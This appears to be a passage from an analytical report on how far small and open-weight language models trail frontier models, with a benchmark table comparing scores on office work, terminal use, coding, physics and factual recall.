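The accuracy gap can grow even when the time lag stays constant. If small models stay 6 months behind a frontier that gains 2 points a month, they trail by 12 points. If the frontier speeds up to 4 points a month, the same lag comes to 24 points. Whether this matters depends on the job. A company that needs to split card transactions into fields gains little from a frontier model's ability to do research-level physics, but even small differences matter to a company that needs the best available model for programming.

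The size of the gap varies a great deal between tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares two small models, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B, which had the same overall score in November 2026. The table takes the better of the two on each test and sets it against the best model of any kind in late October:

| Test | Better small model | Best model | Best model's score divided by small model's |
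|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 53% | 78% | 1.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer work with typed commands) | 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 46% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (research-level physics) | 16% | 72% | 4.5 |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard exam questions) | 15% | 68% | 4.5 |

No small model was this good at everything. Qwen3.8 27B scored only 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Nanbeige4.3-33B scored 7% on HLE-Diamond. The gap also varies by test for open-weight models of any size. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so open-weight models had no lag on that test. On cybersecurity, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind.

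A lag of years is most plausible in factual recall. GPT-5, released in August 2025, answered 39% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, the recall test described earlier. Sixteen months later, the best of three small models, MiniCPM5-15B, answered 23%. The 4-billion-parameter Nanbeige model answered 19% and Qwen3.8 27B answered 17%. These three were tested on a slightly harder version, but that can't account for a difference this large. Small models are improving even at recall. Qwen3.5 4B, about the same size as the new Nanbeige model, answered only 12.8% correctly on the older version.
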